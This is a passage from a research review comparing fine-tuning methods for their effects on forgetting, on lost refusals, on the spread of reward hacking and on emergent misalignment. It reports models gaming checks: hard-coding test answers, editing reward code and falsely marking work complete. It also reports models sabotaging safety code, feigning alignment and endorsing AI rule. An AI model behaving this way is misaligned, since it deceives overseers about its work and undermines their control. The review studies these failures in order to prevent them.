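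Chen and colleagues think real language models resemble the two-curve version because they already have many kinds of behavior. That is plausible, but the example can't establish it. The example shows that changing the starting model can change how the same two objectives rank.

Training settings can also close the gap. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) gave SFT a lower learning rate and smaller batches, so it took many small steps. On tool use with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, this run scored 1 point lower on the new task than a more aggressive SFT run but 9.3 points higher on old abilities. When they repeated Chen and colleagues' general-knowledge experiment on the 8-billion-parameter Llama, SFT matched GRPO's gain with essentially no forgetting. An on-policy form of imitation also forgot when they tuned it only for the new task. Shenfeld and colleagues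 had already compared the best runs from a sweep of learning rates and batch sizes, so tuning probably doesn't explain the whole gap they found.

The source of the demonstrations also matters. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), SFT on demonstrations from a Qwen model caused much broader forgetting in a Gemma model than in another Qwen model. The Qwen model trained with SFT even beat the RL models on a difficult science test outside its training data.

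### Cases that don't fit the KL curve

Chen and colleagues also checked whether KL predicted forgetting in their own experiments. Across two small models and all three tasks, the correlation between forward KL and the loss on other tasks was 0.52. The table shows the results after training on general knowledge. "Own answers" means SFT on correct answers that the starting model wrote.

| Model | Training | Loss on other tasks | KL |
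|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | SFT, own answers | 34.6 points | 39.3 |
| Llama 1B | SFT, larger model's answers | 28.9 points | 48.4 |
| Llama 1B | GRPO | 0.3 points | 4.1 |
| Qwen 1.5B | SFT, own answers | 14.0 points | 3.0 |
| Qwen 1.5B | SFT, larger model's answers | 11.9 points | 9.2 |
| Qwen 1.5B | GRPO | 0.5 points | 0.4 |

GRPO had both the lowest KL and the least forgetting, as the law predicts. But in both models, SFT on the larger model's answers produced a higher KL than SFT on the model's own answers, yet caused less forgetting. On Countdown, GRPO gave the Llama model a KL of 70.6, far higher than any run in the table, and caused no forgetting. KL on long puzzle solutions may not be comparable with KL on general-knowledge answers, in which case the law would need a separate curve for each task. The researchers estimated each KL from only 100 examples.

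SFT on a model's own answers caused heavy forgetting, which is surprising because those answers follow the filtered distribution that is, in theory, closest to the starting model. Chen and colleagues kept at most five answers per prompt, and the model probably memorized them instead of learning the distribution they came from. When the researchers generated new answers at the start of each pass through the data, SFT caused little or no forgetting. This supports Shenfeld and colleagues' view that on-policy data matter, even where the KL values don't match the amount of forgetting.

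Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) report a sharper exception in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on science questions with SFT, then continued training with a variant of GRPO. The RL model kept more of its old abilities than the SFT model despite a larger KL from the base model. It also kept 72.5% of the attention heads (processing units in the network) that the base model had used for the task, compared with 59.0% for SFT. However, they measured KL on the old tasks, not the new one, so this result doesn't directly contradict the law. It does show that the prompts used to measure KL can change which method looks closer to the base model.

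*GFT* (2026), from another group, reports KL on the training data for a 1.5-billion-parameter math model. As expected, the SFT model had the largest KL and forgot the most, while the GRPO model stayed close to the base model and kept most of its abilities.

### Does the pattern extend to refusals?

*Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares models before and after training on math or code. Across all the harmful test prompts, the share of harmful answers fell by 3.2 percentage points after RL with automatically checked answers and rose by 24.8 points after SFT. This resembles the forgetting result, with safety in place of ability, but the averages combine very different models. For example, the RL average includes a math model that gave harmful answers to 62.6% of one set of prompts before training and fewer afterward. The table shows only the models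 that started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, all trained for math.

| Model | Harmful answers, general prompts | Harmful answers, hate-speech prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.9% | 6.7% |
| RL | 15.7% | 6.7% |
| SFT (OpenThinker) | 27.5% | 5.6% |
| SFT (s1.1) | 50.3% | 20.2% |

RL still did some damage on the general prompts, but less than SFT. The two SFT models differ widely, which suggests that the training data matter as much as the method. The models did not share a dataset or a KL budget, so we can't tell from the table whether the method or the KL distance explains the differences.

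Cho and colleagues prove a theorem that suggests why RL might preserve safety. Under the tilted policy, safety on a prompt changes only if safe answers are more or less likely than others to earn reward. Correct solutions to a math problem are as safe as wrong ones, so safety should stay the same. But the theorem doesn't account for the weights that prompts share in a real network, so it is little help in predicting whether refusals will disappear as a side effect of math training.

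*RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that ordinary SFT on harmless grade-school math problems substantially weakened refusal in two models, though less than fine-tuning on harmful data did.

No study seems to have plotted lost refusals against KL for several methods. The benchmarks that Shenfeld et al. used for language models contained no harmful requests. Chen et al. and Joshi et al. tested refusal and resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), but their headline scores average these results with general abilities. A law that predicts average accuracy could still fail to predict lost refusals, because a model can stop refusing on rare prompts while its average KL stays small.

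### How safety training survives later fine-tuning

How fragile safety behavior is could also depend on how developers trained it. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) trained models to be safe with SFT or DPO, then measured harmful answers before and after fine-tuning them on ordinary instructions. They compared standard safety data with what they call natural data. For SFT, the natural answers explain why a particular request is harmful instead of repeating a stock refusal. For DPO, the preferred answers are safe and helpful ones that the model itself wrote.

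| Safety training | Model | Harmful answers after safety training | After ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, stock refusals | Mistral-7B | 23.9% | 86.5% |
| SFT, natural answers | Mistral-7B | 10.5% | 70.1% |
| SFT, stock refusals | Llama-3-8B | 41.9% | 79.8% |
| SFT, natural answers | Llama-3-8B | 35.1% | 60.6% |
| DPO, standard pairs | Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.1% | 75.4% |
| DPO, natural pairs | Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.2% | 71.3% |
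| DPO, standard pairs | Vicuna-7B | 7.6% | 48.5% |
| DPO, natural pairs | Vicuna-7B | 3.5% | 45.8% |

Fine-tuning on harmless instructions undid much of the safety training in every row of the table. DPO made the Mistral model almost perfectly safe at first, but about three in four of its answers were harmful after ordinary fine-tuning. The table doesn't show whether SFT or DPO gives more durable safety. SFT started from pretrained models, while DPO started from models already trained to follow instructions. A fair test would apply both to the same model with the same safety data.

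Zhang and colleagues also measured how unusual each safety-trained model's answers to harmful prompts were under the original model, using perplexity. The logarithm of perplexity is roughly the per-token average of

$$-\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \;=\; \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \;-\; \log \pi(y \mid x)$$

over the trained model's own answers. The first term averages to the reverse KL and the second to the model's own randomness, which is never negative. The logarithm of perplexity is therefore roughly an upper limit on the KL per token. For Mistral-7B, perplexity was 30.0 with stock refusals and 2.8 with natural answers, which gives limits of about 3.4 and 1.0 nats. Stock refusals leave little randomness, so the true KL is probably close to the limit for them.

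Within each SFT setting, models with higher perplexity tended to lose more safety in later fine-tuning, with correlations of 0.49 to 0.67. The correlation fell to 0.28 when the researchers combined all the settings, and below a perplexity of about 3, lower values brought little further benefit. The researchers recommend perplexity as a quick way to screen safety data but don't claim that it causes the loss of safety. These results suggest that safety training that moves a model further from its usual answers tends to be less durable. Zhao and colleagues found that a larger KL went with better resistance to jailbreaks, but both findings could be true because jailbreaks and later fine-tuning are different threats.

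Safety training can also cause forgetting by damaging a model's reasoning. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Erichson and Dong, 2026) trained models on their own fresh answers, guided by a frozen copy of the same model that had extra safety instructions. With matched data, this balanced safety and reasoning better than training on fixed demonstrations, by up to 8.85 points on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The updates concentrated on the early tokens that determine whether a model complies, so the advantage may come partly from where the method changes the answer and not only from how much it changes the model overall.

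## Does reward hacking spread alike under expert iteration, policy-gradient RL and supervised fine-tuning?

A model that learns to exploit one flawed reward may go on to exploit others. In experiments so far, hacking has spread this way after expert iteration, supervised fine-tuning and policy-gradient RL. If the training method determined whether hacking spreads, it should have spread only in models that learned it by pursuing reward, not in those that learned it by imitating examples.

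However, these experiments measure spread in different ways. Some researchers change only the system prompt, the standing instruction a model receives before the user's request. Others test the model on new tasks with different flaws, or look for misbehavior that was never rewarded, such as sabotage.

### Expert iteration on flawed scores

In 2024, AI safety researchers published an early test of this question online. They built eight multiple-choice datasets in which a dishonest, harmful or unhelpful answer could earn the highest score. The four training datasets contained hacks already seen in real models, such as agreeing with the user's stated opinion. The four test datasets offered more serious hacks, including answers that would affect the outside world.

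The researchers first taught GPT-3.5 Turbo to reason in a hidden scratchpad, a passage before the answer that the scoring ignored. The model could therefore reason about its score without penalty, and the researchers could read what it wrote.

They then ran 15 rounds of expert iteration, with 400 prompts per round and five answers to each prompt. By the end, the model hacked 2.6 times as often on the test datasets, although it had never trained on them. The increase ranged from 1 percentage point on a dataset about an email assistant to 19 points on one about choosing code. In its scratchpad, the model also reasoned more often about what the other person believed and how its answer would score. Such reasoning can help a model exploit many flawed scoring methods, so it may be why the hacking spread to new tasks.

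The same researchers also taught hacking by imitation, either by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on hacking answers that GPT-4 had written or by putting 20 of those answers in the prompt. Hacking on unfamiliar datasets was then 1.3 to 2 times as common as under the best baseline. The fine-tuned models hacked 35% of the time with a scratchpad and 25% without one. Examples in the prompt had little effect on hacking in the four test datasets.

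Expert iteration seems to have spread hacking further than imitation, but the figures aren't comparable. The 2.6 for expert iteration is relative to the same model before expert iteration. The 1.3 to 2 for imitation is relative to the better of an unmodified model and one trained on honest answers, and training on honest answers also raised hacking in most settings. Every expert-iteration prompt had a flaw to exploit, but only about half of the imitation prompts did.

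Another test suggests that imitation can be enough to spread hacking. After they fine-tuned the model on naturally occurring flattery, hacking rose on all the datasets except those about code and email. In some cases it rose more than after training on answers with explicit reasoning about how to hack. All of these hacks were easy to carry out, and between half and all of the training prompts invited them, a far higher share than in real training.

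### Imitating demonstrations of hacks

More recent work has used supervised fine-tuning on larger collections of hacks. In 2025, Taylor and colleagues published *School of Reward Hacks*, which consists mostly of demonstrations in which an assistant exploits the evaluation of a harmless task. They reported that models fine-tuned on it also misbehaved in other ways.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, combined these demonstrations with another set and used them to fine-tune two small open models. Every training example began with the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant." They then asked the models for short programs and showed them some of the tests. They counted an answer as a hack if it passed the visible tests by treating them as special cases and failed the hidden ones.

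Qwen3-4B hacked on 69.0% of problems under its training prompt and on 69.5% under other prompts, such as ones that cast it as a merchant or a noir detective. For Llama-3.1-8B, the rates were 87.9% and 87.1%, respectively. Imitation alone therefore taught both models to reward hack, and the behavior spread fully to new system prompts.

Hacking spread less when the researchers instead trained under three prompts with distinctive personas. It averaged 78.0% under the training prompt and 27.0% under the others. Zhao, Wu and colleagues explain this with the "default persona", their term for the character a model adopts without a system prompt. They argue that if the training prompt elicits a character similar to the default persona, fine-tuning changes something that all the characters share.

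One study tested 120 fine-tuned models on four behaviors, including flattery and a habit of mentioning goblins. The further the training prompt moved a model's internal activations from the default, the less the new behavior spread to other prompts. The correlation was 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B. All 120 models were trained by supervised fine-tuning, so differences in training method can't explain why some behaviors spread further than others.

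Hacks can also spread to new kinds of exploit. In *Investigating reward hacking*, EleutherAI fine-tuned models on some kinds of exploit and tested them on others absent from the training data. Hacking of the unfamiliar kinds increased, more so in OpenAI's GPT-OSS models than in Qwen 3.

### Hacking learned through policy-gradient RL

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., Anthropic, 2025) gives evidence that hacking spreads under reinforcement learning. Claude models learned to hack coding tasks during RL. In unrelated settings, they then cooperated with malicious users, sabotaged safety-related code and pretended to share their developers' aims.

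In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced the broad pattern on an open model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They trained it with GRPO on 103 coding problems whose tests they had deliberately broken so that correct programs would fail. The system prompt hinted at ways to pass the tests anyway. In the runs where the model learned to hack, nearly every answer was a hack by the end.

The researchers then scored the models for misalignment using an automated auditor, which held conversations designed to provoke misbehavior, and two scenarios that gave the model a chance to blackmail someone or frame a colleague. Misalignment rose as hacking began, but not in runs where the model never learned to hack.

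The researchers also repeated the training with a system prompt that described hacking as acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting. These models still hacked, but their misalignment scores were close to those of models that never learned to hack. Because the algorithm, problems and reward were the same in both versions, the change of prompt alone determined whether hacking led to broader misbehavior. This is hard to explain if the spread depends on the training method.

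Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce the Anthropic findings on other open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. High misalignment did not appear consistently across their runs, and they found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting. So even within RL, broader misalignment depends on details that nobody has identified.

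Zhao, Wu and colleagues tested whether a prompt could switch hacking off after RL. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on programming problems, using a flawed check that gave full reward for either a correct program or a particular exploit. The training prompt described the model as an expert programmer and didn't mention hacking. One of the test prompts told the model to solve problems normally and not to hack.

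The table shows the results, averaged over several runs. One KL penalty applied under the training prompt, as is usual in RL, and the other applied only when there was no system prompt.

| Training | Hacking, training prompt | Hacking, prompt forbidding it | Correct programs, training prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 38.0% |
| GRPO | 49.8% | 53.6% | 45.4% |
| GRPO, usual KL penalty | 0% | 0% | 40.7% |
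| GRPO, KL penalty without a system prompt | 0.2% | 0% | 44.2% |

The instruction not to hack had no effect on the model trained with plain GRPO. The usual KL penalty prevented hacking but removed most of the gain in accuracy. The penalty without a system prompt prevented hacking and kept most of the gain, although accuracy varied by several points between runs and the differences are uncertain.

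A KL penalty should, in principle, suppress a rare exploit much more than an ordinary improvement. If the starting model used the exploit once in a million answers, using it half the time would require at least 6.2 nats by the two-outcome formula, whereas raising accuracy from 38.0% to 45.4% would require only about 0.011 nats. The usual penalty suppressed both, so a real training run uses more KL than these minimums. The two penalties had the same weight of 0.05 but very different effects on accuracy, so it matters which prompts the penalty applies to as well as how strong it is.

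### The studies side by side

The table lists the main experiments. "KL reported" means that the researchers published how far the model had moved.

| Experiment | Method | Model | What training rewarded or showed | Spread | KL reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice datasets (2024) | Expert iteration | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Reward for flattery and similar hacks | 2.6 times as much hacking on new datasets | No |
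| Same datasets | Supervised fine-tuning or examples in the prompt | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Written examples of hacks | 1.3 to 2 times as much hacking as the best baseline | No |
| Zhao, Wu and colleagues | Supervised fine-tuning | Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B | Examples that exploit a stated evaluation | Equally common under other system prompts | No |
| Same paper | GRPO | Qwen3-4B | Reward from a flawed code check | Equally common under a prompt forbidding it | No, used only as a penalty |
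| Jose and Stastny | GRPO | Llama-3.3-70B | Reward from wrong tests, with hints | Broader misalignment in unrelated scenarios | No |

Hacking spread beyond its training setting in every row, which is evidence against the simplest form of the method view, in which only reward-seeking training produces a general habit. We can't conclude that the methods spread hacking equally, because the models, the hacks and the tests all differ. The comparisons also aren't matched on KL. If RL moved a model three times as far in KL as imitation did, a similar degree of spread would mean that RL spread hacking only about a third as much per nat.

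The closest comparison is on Qwen3-4B, which hacked about as often under new prompts as under its training prompt after either method. After supervised fine-tuning, it hacked 69.0% of the time under its training prompt and 69.5% under others. After GRPO, the rates were 49.8% under its training prompt and 50.0% on average under the other three. But the two experiments involved different exploits, and none of the prompts tested after supervised fine-tuning forbade hacking.

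Training methods can apply different amounts of optimization pressure even when the amount of training is the same. *Echo Chamber* (2025) applied expert iteration and PPO to the same small models, which had learned mathematics from a mixture of datasets with different solution styles. After a comparable number of training samples, the expert-iteration model was less accurate than the PPO model and hadn't developed a strong preference for any one style. The experiment studied style rather than hacking, but it suggests that expert iteration may also amplify a hack more slowly than PPO.

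The starting model can also confound the comparison. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) deliberately used models from late 2024, before RL with automatically checked answers became standard in post-training. A newer model may already have learned to hack during its developer's RL, and a researcher could mistake that hacking for an effect of the new training. Qwen3-4B dates from 2025, so this could affect the RL results above.

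*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) concludes from text versions of simple grid-based tests that reward hacking results from optimizing a proxy with a capable model, rather than from particular training choices. The spread of hacking across methods fits that conclusion but doesn't explain why some models learn to hack and others don't under the same flawed reward.

### Discovering a hack and imitating one

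Reinforcement learning can find hacks that nobody demonstrated, whereas supervised fine-tuning on fixed examples can teach only what the examples contain and what the model generalizes from them. This is the strongest reason to think RL carries a risk of its own.

RL reinforces only answers that the model samples. If a model produces a particular hack with probability $p$ per answer, the chance that the hack appears at least once in $N$ answers is

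$$1 - (1-p)^N$$

In each run by Zhao, Wu and colleagues, the model wrote 51,200 answers (200 updates, with 16 answers to each of 16 prompts per update). If a hack's probability stayed constant during training, a hack that occurs once in 10,000 answers on average would appear at least once in 99.4% of runs, while one that occurs once in a million would appear in only about 5%. Once a hack appears and earns reward, training makes it more common.

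The same formula applies to expert iteration, which also samples from the model. The GPT-3.5 experiment drew about 30,000 answers over its 15 rounds. Policy gradients, expert iteration and best-of-n can therefore all discover reward hacks, because they all sample from the model and score the results.

*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) compared how well RL and best-of-n find loopholes in sets of rules. The table shows recall, the share of loopholes each method found.

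| Rules | Best-of-n | RL |
|---|---|---|
| Historical | 53.8% | 61.3% |
| Synthetic | 44.2% | 52.0% |
| Fictional | 60.6% | 52.1% |

RL did better than best-of-n on two of the three sets and worse on the third. RL training on one set also carried over to the others. The best checkpoint of a model trained only on the historical rules found over 15 points more loopholes in each of the other sets than a model trained directly on that set. Best-of-n can't produce this transfer because it leaves the weights unchanged.

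#### Finding rarer hacks with the same training algorithm

How a model generates its samples also affects which reward hacks it discovers. *Honesty to Subterfuge* (McKee-Reid, Sträter et al., 2024) studied a task in which a model could earn reward by falsely marking its work as complete. GPT-4o mini never did so in 10,000 independent attempts. When it could see its reward, reflect and try again within the same conversation, it found the hack in 2% of conversations, without any training. More capable models of the time found it much more often.

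The researchers then trained GPT-4o mini by expert iteration on a sequence of tasks that began with flattery and became more serious. They generated the training samples either from single attempts or from repeated attempts with reflection, using the same number of output tokens for each method. They tested both versions, without reflection, on a final task that neither had trained on, in which the model could edit the code that computed its reward.

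The model never edited that code after training on single attempts, though two of the three runs ended early because the hacking hadn't spread far enough to continue. After training on samples from reflection, the model edited the code in two of three runs, although rarely. The training algorithm was the same, so the difference came from the samples. The experiment was small, and the tasks gave high reward only for hacking, so the researchers caution against drawing conclusions about commercial training.

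#### A few demonstrations followed by RL

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) combines demonstration and RL in one setting. A model receives a number puzzle and the program that checks the solution, and it can edit both. It earns reward when the check passes. The researchers separately record whether the model solved the original puzzle, so they can count hacks exactly.

Of eight models first trained with GRPO alone, two learned to hack, and the other six improved at the puzzle. Next, the models were fine-tuned on 15,599 solutions by o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, before RL began. About 1.2% of these solutions, fewer than 200, were hacks that o4-mini had produced without being asked. The filter kept them because they passed the check.

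The models still almost never hacked after this supervised stage. During RL, several of them began to hack within 100 steps, and Qwen2.5-7B reached a hacking rate of 96.3% in the final evaluation. Llama-3.1-8B never began to hack, so demonstrations were not enough to make every model hack.

The demonstrations also affected which hack a model used. Nearly all hacks by a model that had learned through RL alone changed the puzzle to fit an answer it could compute, whereas nearly all hacks by Qwen2.5-7B, which had seen o4-mini's solutions, altered the check.

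Reward hacking also spread to ordinary programming problems in HumanEval, a standard benchmark. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the share of hacks rose from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B over the two stages of training. For Qwen3-8B, it was 3% after supervised fine-tuning and 17% after RL. The models hard-coded the expected answers to the visible tests instead of altering the check, so they had learned more than one trick. A language model judged which solutions were hacks, and its agreement with human labels ranged from moderate to substantial.

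#### Does the difference come from the method or the data?

Whether a model finds a hack depends largely on data. Once one model has produced a hack, another can learn it by imitation, as happened with o4-mini's solutions. In Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments, imitating an RL-trained model also reproduced RL's pattern of forgetting. A developer who replaces RL with imitation of an RL-trained model may therefore reproduce its hacks.

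Once a hack has appeared, its spread depends more on the training method. The supervised stage of *Countdown-Code* taught the models to imitate data that were 98.8% honest, and they almost never hacked. RL then rewarded hacks and honest solutions equally, because both passed the check.

Even that doesn't explain why hacking took over. In theory, RL with a pass-or-fail reward only removes the starting model's failing answers. If a model solves a puzzle honestly 40% of the time and hacks it 1.2% of the time, removing the failures would leave about 97% honest solutions and 3% hacks, far from the 96.3% hacks that Qwen2.5-7B reached. Hacking probably spread because the same hack works on every puzzle, so reinforcing it on one makes it more common on all the others, while an honest solution is specific to its puzzle. In theory, the share of hacks would be higher on puzzles that the model can't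 solve, which may account for part of the gap.

The methods also differ when a KL penalty limits changes to how the model behaves without a system prompt. After supervised fine-tuning with such a penalty, Qwen3-4B still hacked 74.2% of the time under its training prompt, but only 10.7% under other prompts. With a similar penalty during GRPO, it almost never hacked under any prompt. Zhao, Wu and colleagues suggest that the penalty made the exploit less likely everywhere, so RL had fewer chances to sample and reinforce it, whereas supervised fine-tuning kept supplying examples of it. The two penalties used opposite directions of KL, which may also have contributed.

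If this explanation is right, a KL limit may protect a model better against hacks it would have to discover than against hacks it is shown, so the supervised data need a separate check. Khalifa and colleagues removed the hacking solutions from the o4-mini data and repeated the same RL on Qwen2.5-7B. Hacking stayed close to zero throughout, and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles legitimately, more than with any of the penalties or warnings they tried during RL.

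## Direction against magnitude in emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is broad misbehavior that appears after training on a narrow kind of bad example. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to some questions unrelated to code, including statements in favor of AI ruling over people. Reward hacking can cause the same effect, as in the runs on deliberately broken coding tests.

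The recipe is simple, so researchers can change the data, the amount of training or the method while keeping much of the rest the same. In the experiments below, they measured the amount of optimization by training steps, learning rate or training loss, but did not report how far the models moved in KL divergence.

### Good and bad data with the same recipe

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, repeated the original experiment on GPT-4o. They fine-tuned one copy on insecure code and another on secure code, then asked both the eight open-ended questions from the original study. A judge model classified 7.5% of the insecure-code model's answers as misaligned, compared with 0.2% for the secure-code model. The table shows results on other tests, where higher scores are better.

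| Test | Before fine-tuning | Secure code | Insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment score on sentence completions | 91.8% | 90.4% | 77.0% |
| Deception test | 51.4% | 50.0% | 26.9% |
| TruthfulQA | 75.5% | 83.0% | 63.5% |
| Refusal of harmful requests | 99.0% | 99.0% | 98.1% |

The model became much more deceptive but still refused almost every harmful request. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on risky financial advice. A developer who tested only refusals would therefore miss emergent misalignment.

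Training two models with the same recipe doesn't guarantee that they move the same distance from the starting model. GPT-4o probably writes fairly secure code already, so training on secure examples may change it less. In Rao and colleagues' runs, the gradients, which determine the size of each update, were smaller on safe advice than on risky advice. Part of the gap between the two GPT-4o models could therefore come from the insecure-code model changing more, not from it changing in a different direction. The TruthfulQA results are harder to explain by distance alone, because training on secure code raised the score by 7.5 points while training on insecure code lowered it by 12.

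Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found the same contrast outside code in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance, with a correct and an incorrect set of answers. GPT-4o became broadly misaligned after training on any of the incorrect sets, but not on any of the correct ones.

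They also compared training on obviously wrong answers, such as advice never to see a doctor, with training on subtly wrong ones. The subtle answers caused slightly more misalignment, although they probably differ less from what GPT-4o would normally write. If larger departures from normal answers caused more misalignment, the obvious answers should have caused more. But models trained on the obvious answers also gave more absurd replies, which the grader counted as incoherent instead of misaligned, so the comparison is uncertain.

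Even good data can make a model misaligned. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, built two datasets from chemistry questions on a public forum, one with the most upvoted answers and one with the most downvoted. Training on either caused broad misalignment, though the downvoted answers caused more.

Emergent misalignment depends on the format of the data as well as its content. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) rewrote bad medical advice as code. For example, a question about eligibility to donate blood became a function that returned the same wrong answer. Across the models and datasets they tested, switching between advice and code formats while keeping the content the same cut misalignment by an average of 52.5%.

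They propose that misalignment spreads mostly to prompts that the original model represents similarly to the training prompts. In 12 combinations of model and dataset, they measured the distance from each test prompt to the average training prompt in the original model's representations. The further away a prompt was, the less harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. For the original models' answers, the correlation was only −0.07. Advice data are closer than code to ordinary user questions, which may be why bad advice causes more misalignment than insecure code.

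### More training on the same data

Checkpoints from a single run share the same model, data and method, so any difference between them comes from the amount of training. Schreiber and Goldstein made this comparison on 12 open models with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters. They trained each model on secure and on insecure code, in most cases with two random seeds. They asked the models to complete 240 sentences, such as one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the completions from 0 to 10, and a model counted as emergently misaligned if the insecure version scored significantly worse than the secure one.

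Only two of the 12 models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, met this standard with both seeds, and three more met it with one. Larger models were more vulnerable (size and severity had a correlation of 0.67, including GPT-4o), but models above 200 billion parameters account for most of that trend. The size threshold seems specific to insecure code, since all 12 models became misaligned when Schreiber and Goldstein trained them on reckless medical advice.

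For each of the seven runs with emergent misalignment, the table gives the step, out of 40, of the last checkpoint without a significant gap between the secure and insecure versions. It also shows how much of the insecure-coding skill the model had learned by then. A dash means that the run showed no significant misalignment.

| Model | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | Step 24, 96.6% learned | Step 12, 75.1% learned |
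| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Step 8, 93.3% learned | Step 8, all learned |
| Llama-3.1-70B | – | Step 28, 87.2% learned |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | – | Step 32, all learned |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | – | Step 36, 98.5% learned |

On average, stopping at that checkpoint kept 93% of the task performance. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that emergent misalignment comes from continuing to train a model after it has learned its task. The amount of training matters, but a step count that is safe for one model may not be safe for another. Even the two Qwen3-235B runs, which differed only in their random seed, diverged at different points, one at step 24 and the other at step 12.

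#### Why misalignment can appear late

A checkpoint without a significant gap can still be slightly misaligned. Rare behaviors take longer to become visible than common ones, even if training adds the same amount to the log-odds of each. For example, if a model starts out writing insecure code 10% of the time and giving malicious answers to ordinary questions 0.01% of the time, the increase in insecure code will become visible first.

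| Added log-odds | Insecure code | Malicious answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.01% |
| 4.4 | 90% | 0.8% |
| 6.7 | 99% | 7.5% |

In the middle row, the model has learned about 90% of the skill, but only about 6 in 720 completions are malicious, probably too few to change an average score reliably. So misalignment seems to appear suddenly, although training pushed the model towards it from the start.

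Schreiber and Goldstein also tested the early-stopped models with system prompts designed to bring out bad behavior. With the prompts labeled malicious, evil and insecure, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B gave misaligned answers 43–48% of the time, compared with 52–53% for the fully trained model and 21–27% for the secure-code model. Stopping early had hidden much of this model's misalignment without preventing it. Early stopping worked better for DeepSeek-V3.1, which gave misaligned answers 45% of the time under the "evil" prompt, compared with 74% for the fully trained model and 36% for the secure-code model.

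#### Limits of the early-stopping result

Two seeds per model is a small sample given how much the seeds disagreed here. Schreiber and Goldstein also used a single judge for all but 100 completions. On those 100, a second judge, GPT-4.1-mini, agreed moderately with the first. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.63 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), slightly below the usual threshold of 0.667.

Early stopping also worked much less well on medical data. Misalignment appeared after an average of 38.6% of the total fall in training loss, and no model could complete 90% of that fall without becoming misaligned. The 38.6% isn't directly comparable with the 93% for code, which measures the coding skill itself. Reckless medical advice also overlaps with the sentence-completion test, which includes questions about harm, so part of the measured misalignment is the behavior the model learned in training.

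Truthfulness followed a different pattern. After code training, scores on TruthfulQA fell in 13 runs, and early stopping avoided the fall in 11 of them. In the other two runs, truthfulness fell before the model had learned much of the task, and one of these models had learned none of it by the last checkpoint before the fall. Developers therefore can't assume that a model will learn its task before it becomes less truthful.

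#### Learning rate and training loss

OpenAI's fine-tuning service doesn't give users access to GPT-4o checkpoints, so Schreiber and Goldstein instead lowered the learning rate to 3% of its default. The gap in alignment score between the secure and insecure models shrank from 2.38 to 0.56 points out of 10, and the insecure model kept 97.7% of its task performance. Smaller updates on the same data removed most of the misalignment, as the amount view predicts.

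Zhang and colleagues asked whether the path training takes matters as well as how far it goes. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice, varying how the learning rate rose and fell over about 300 steps. They looked for pairs of runs in which one run had both a lower training loss and a better alignment score than the other. Such a pair would suggest that the better-aligned run had fit the same data in a safer way.

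With 24 test questions, the largest such advantage was about 16 points out of 100. With 320 questions, it shrank to 1.5 points, so the larger gap was mostly noise. On the larger set, training loss and alignment score had a correlation of 0.84, so lower loss went with worse alignment. For this model and dataset, a closer fit to the bad data predicted more misalignment, regardless of the learning schedule.

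The starting model also mattered. Its internal activations on a test prompt, recorded before fine-tuning, predicted 20–50% of the variation in how harmful the fine-tuned model's answers were. Fine-tuning also changed the activations on test prompts in much the same direction as on the training prompts. The amount of training may set the overall level of misalignment, while the starting model and the data may influence which questions get harmful answers. However, these experiments used only two closely related models and one type of fine-tuning.

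Misalignment can also be quick to undo. Wang and colleagues used about 200 harmless examples to remove it from a model trained on insecure code. Rao and colleagues at first found that 40 examples were enough for their model, which then resisted attempts to misalign it again. But the safe answers in their data were much longer than the risky ones. When they matched the lengths, they could misalign the model again, so the apparent resistance came from the accidental difference in length.

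### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Wang and colleagues also produced emergent misalignment with reinforcement learning. They trained o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, with a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers in one of four areas. The model became broadly misaligned without being shown any bad answers. In its written reasoning, it sometimes adopted another character, such as a "bad boy". A grader gives only a score, which is far less information than thousands of written answers. The researchers suggest that general misalignment is therefore easy to specify, perhaps because the model can already represent it.

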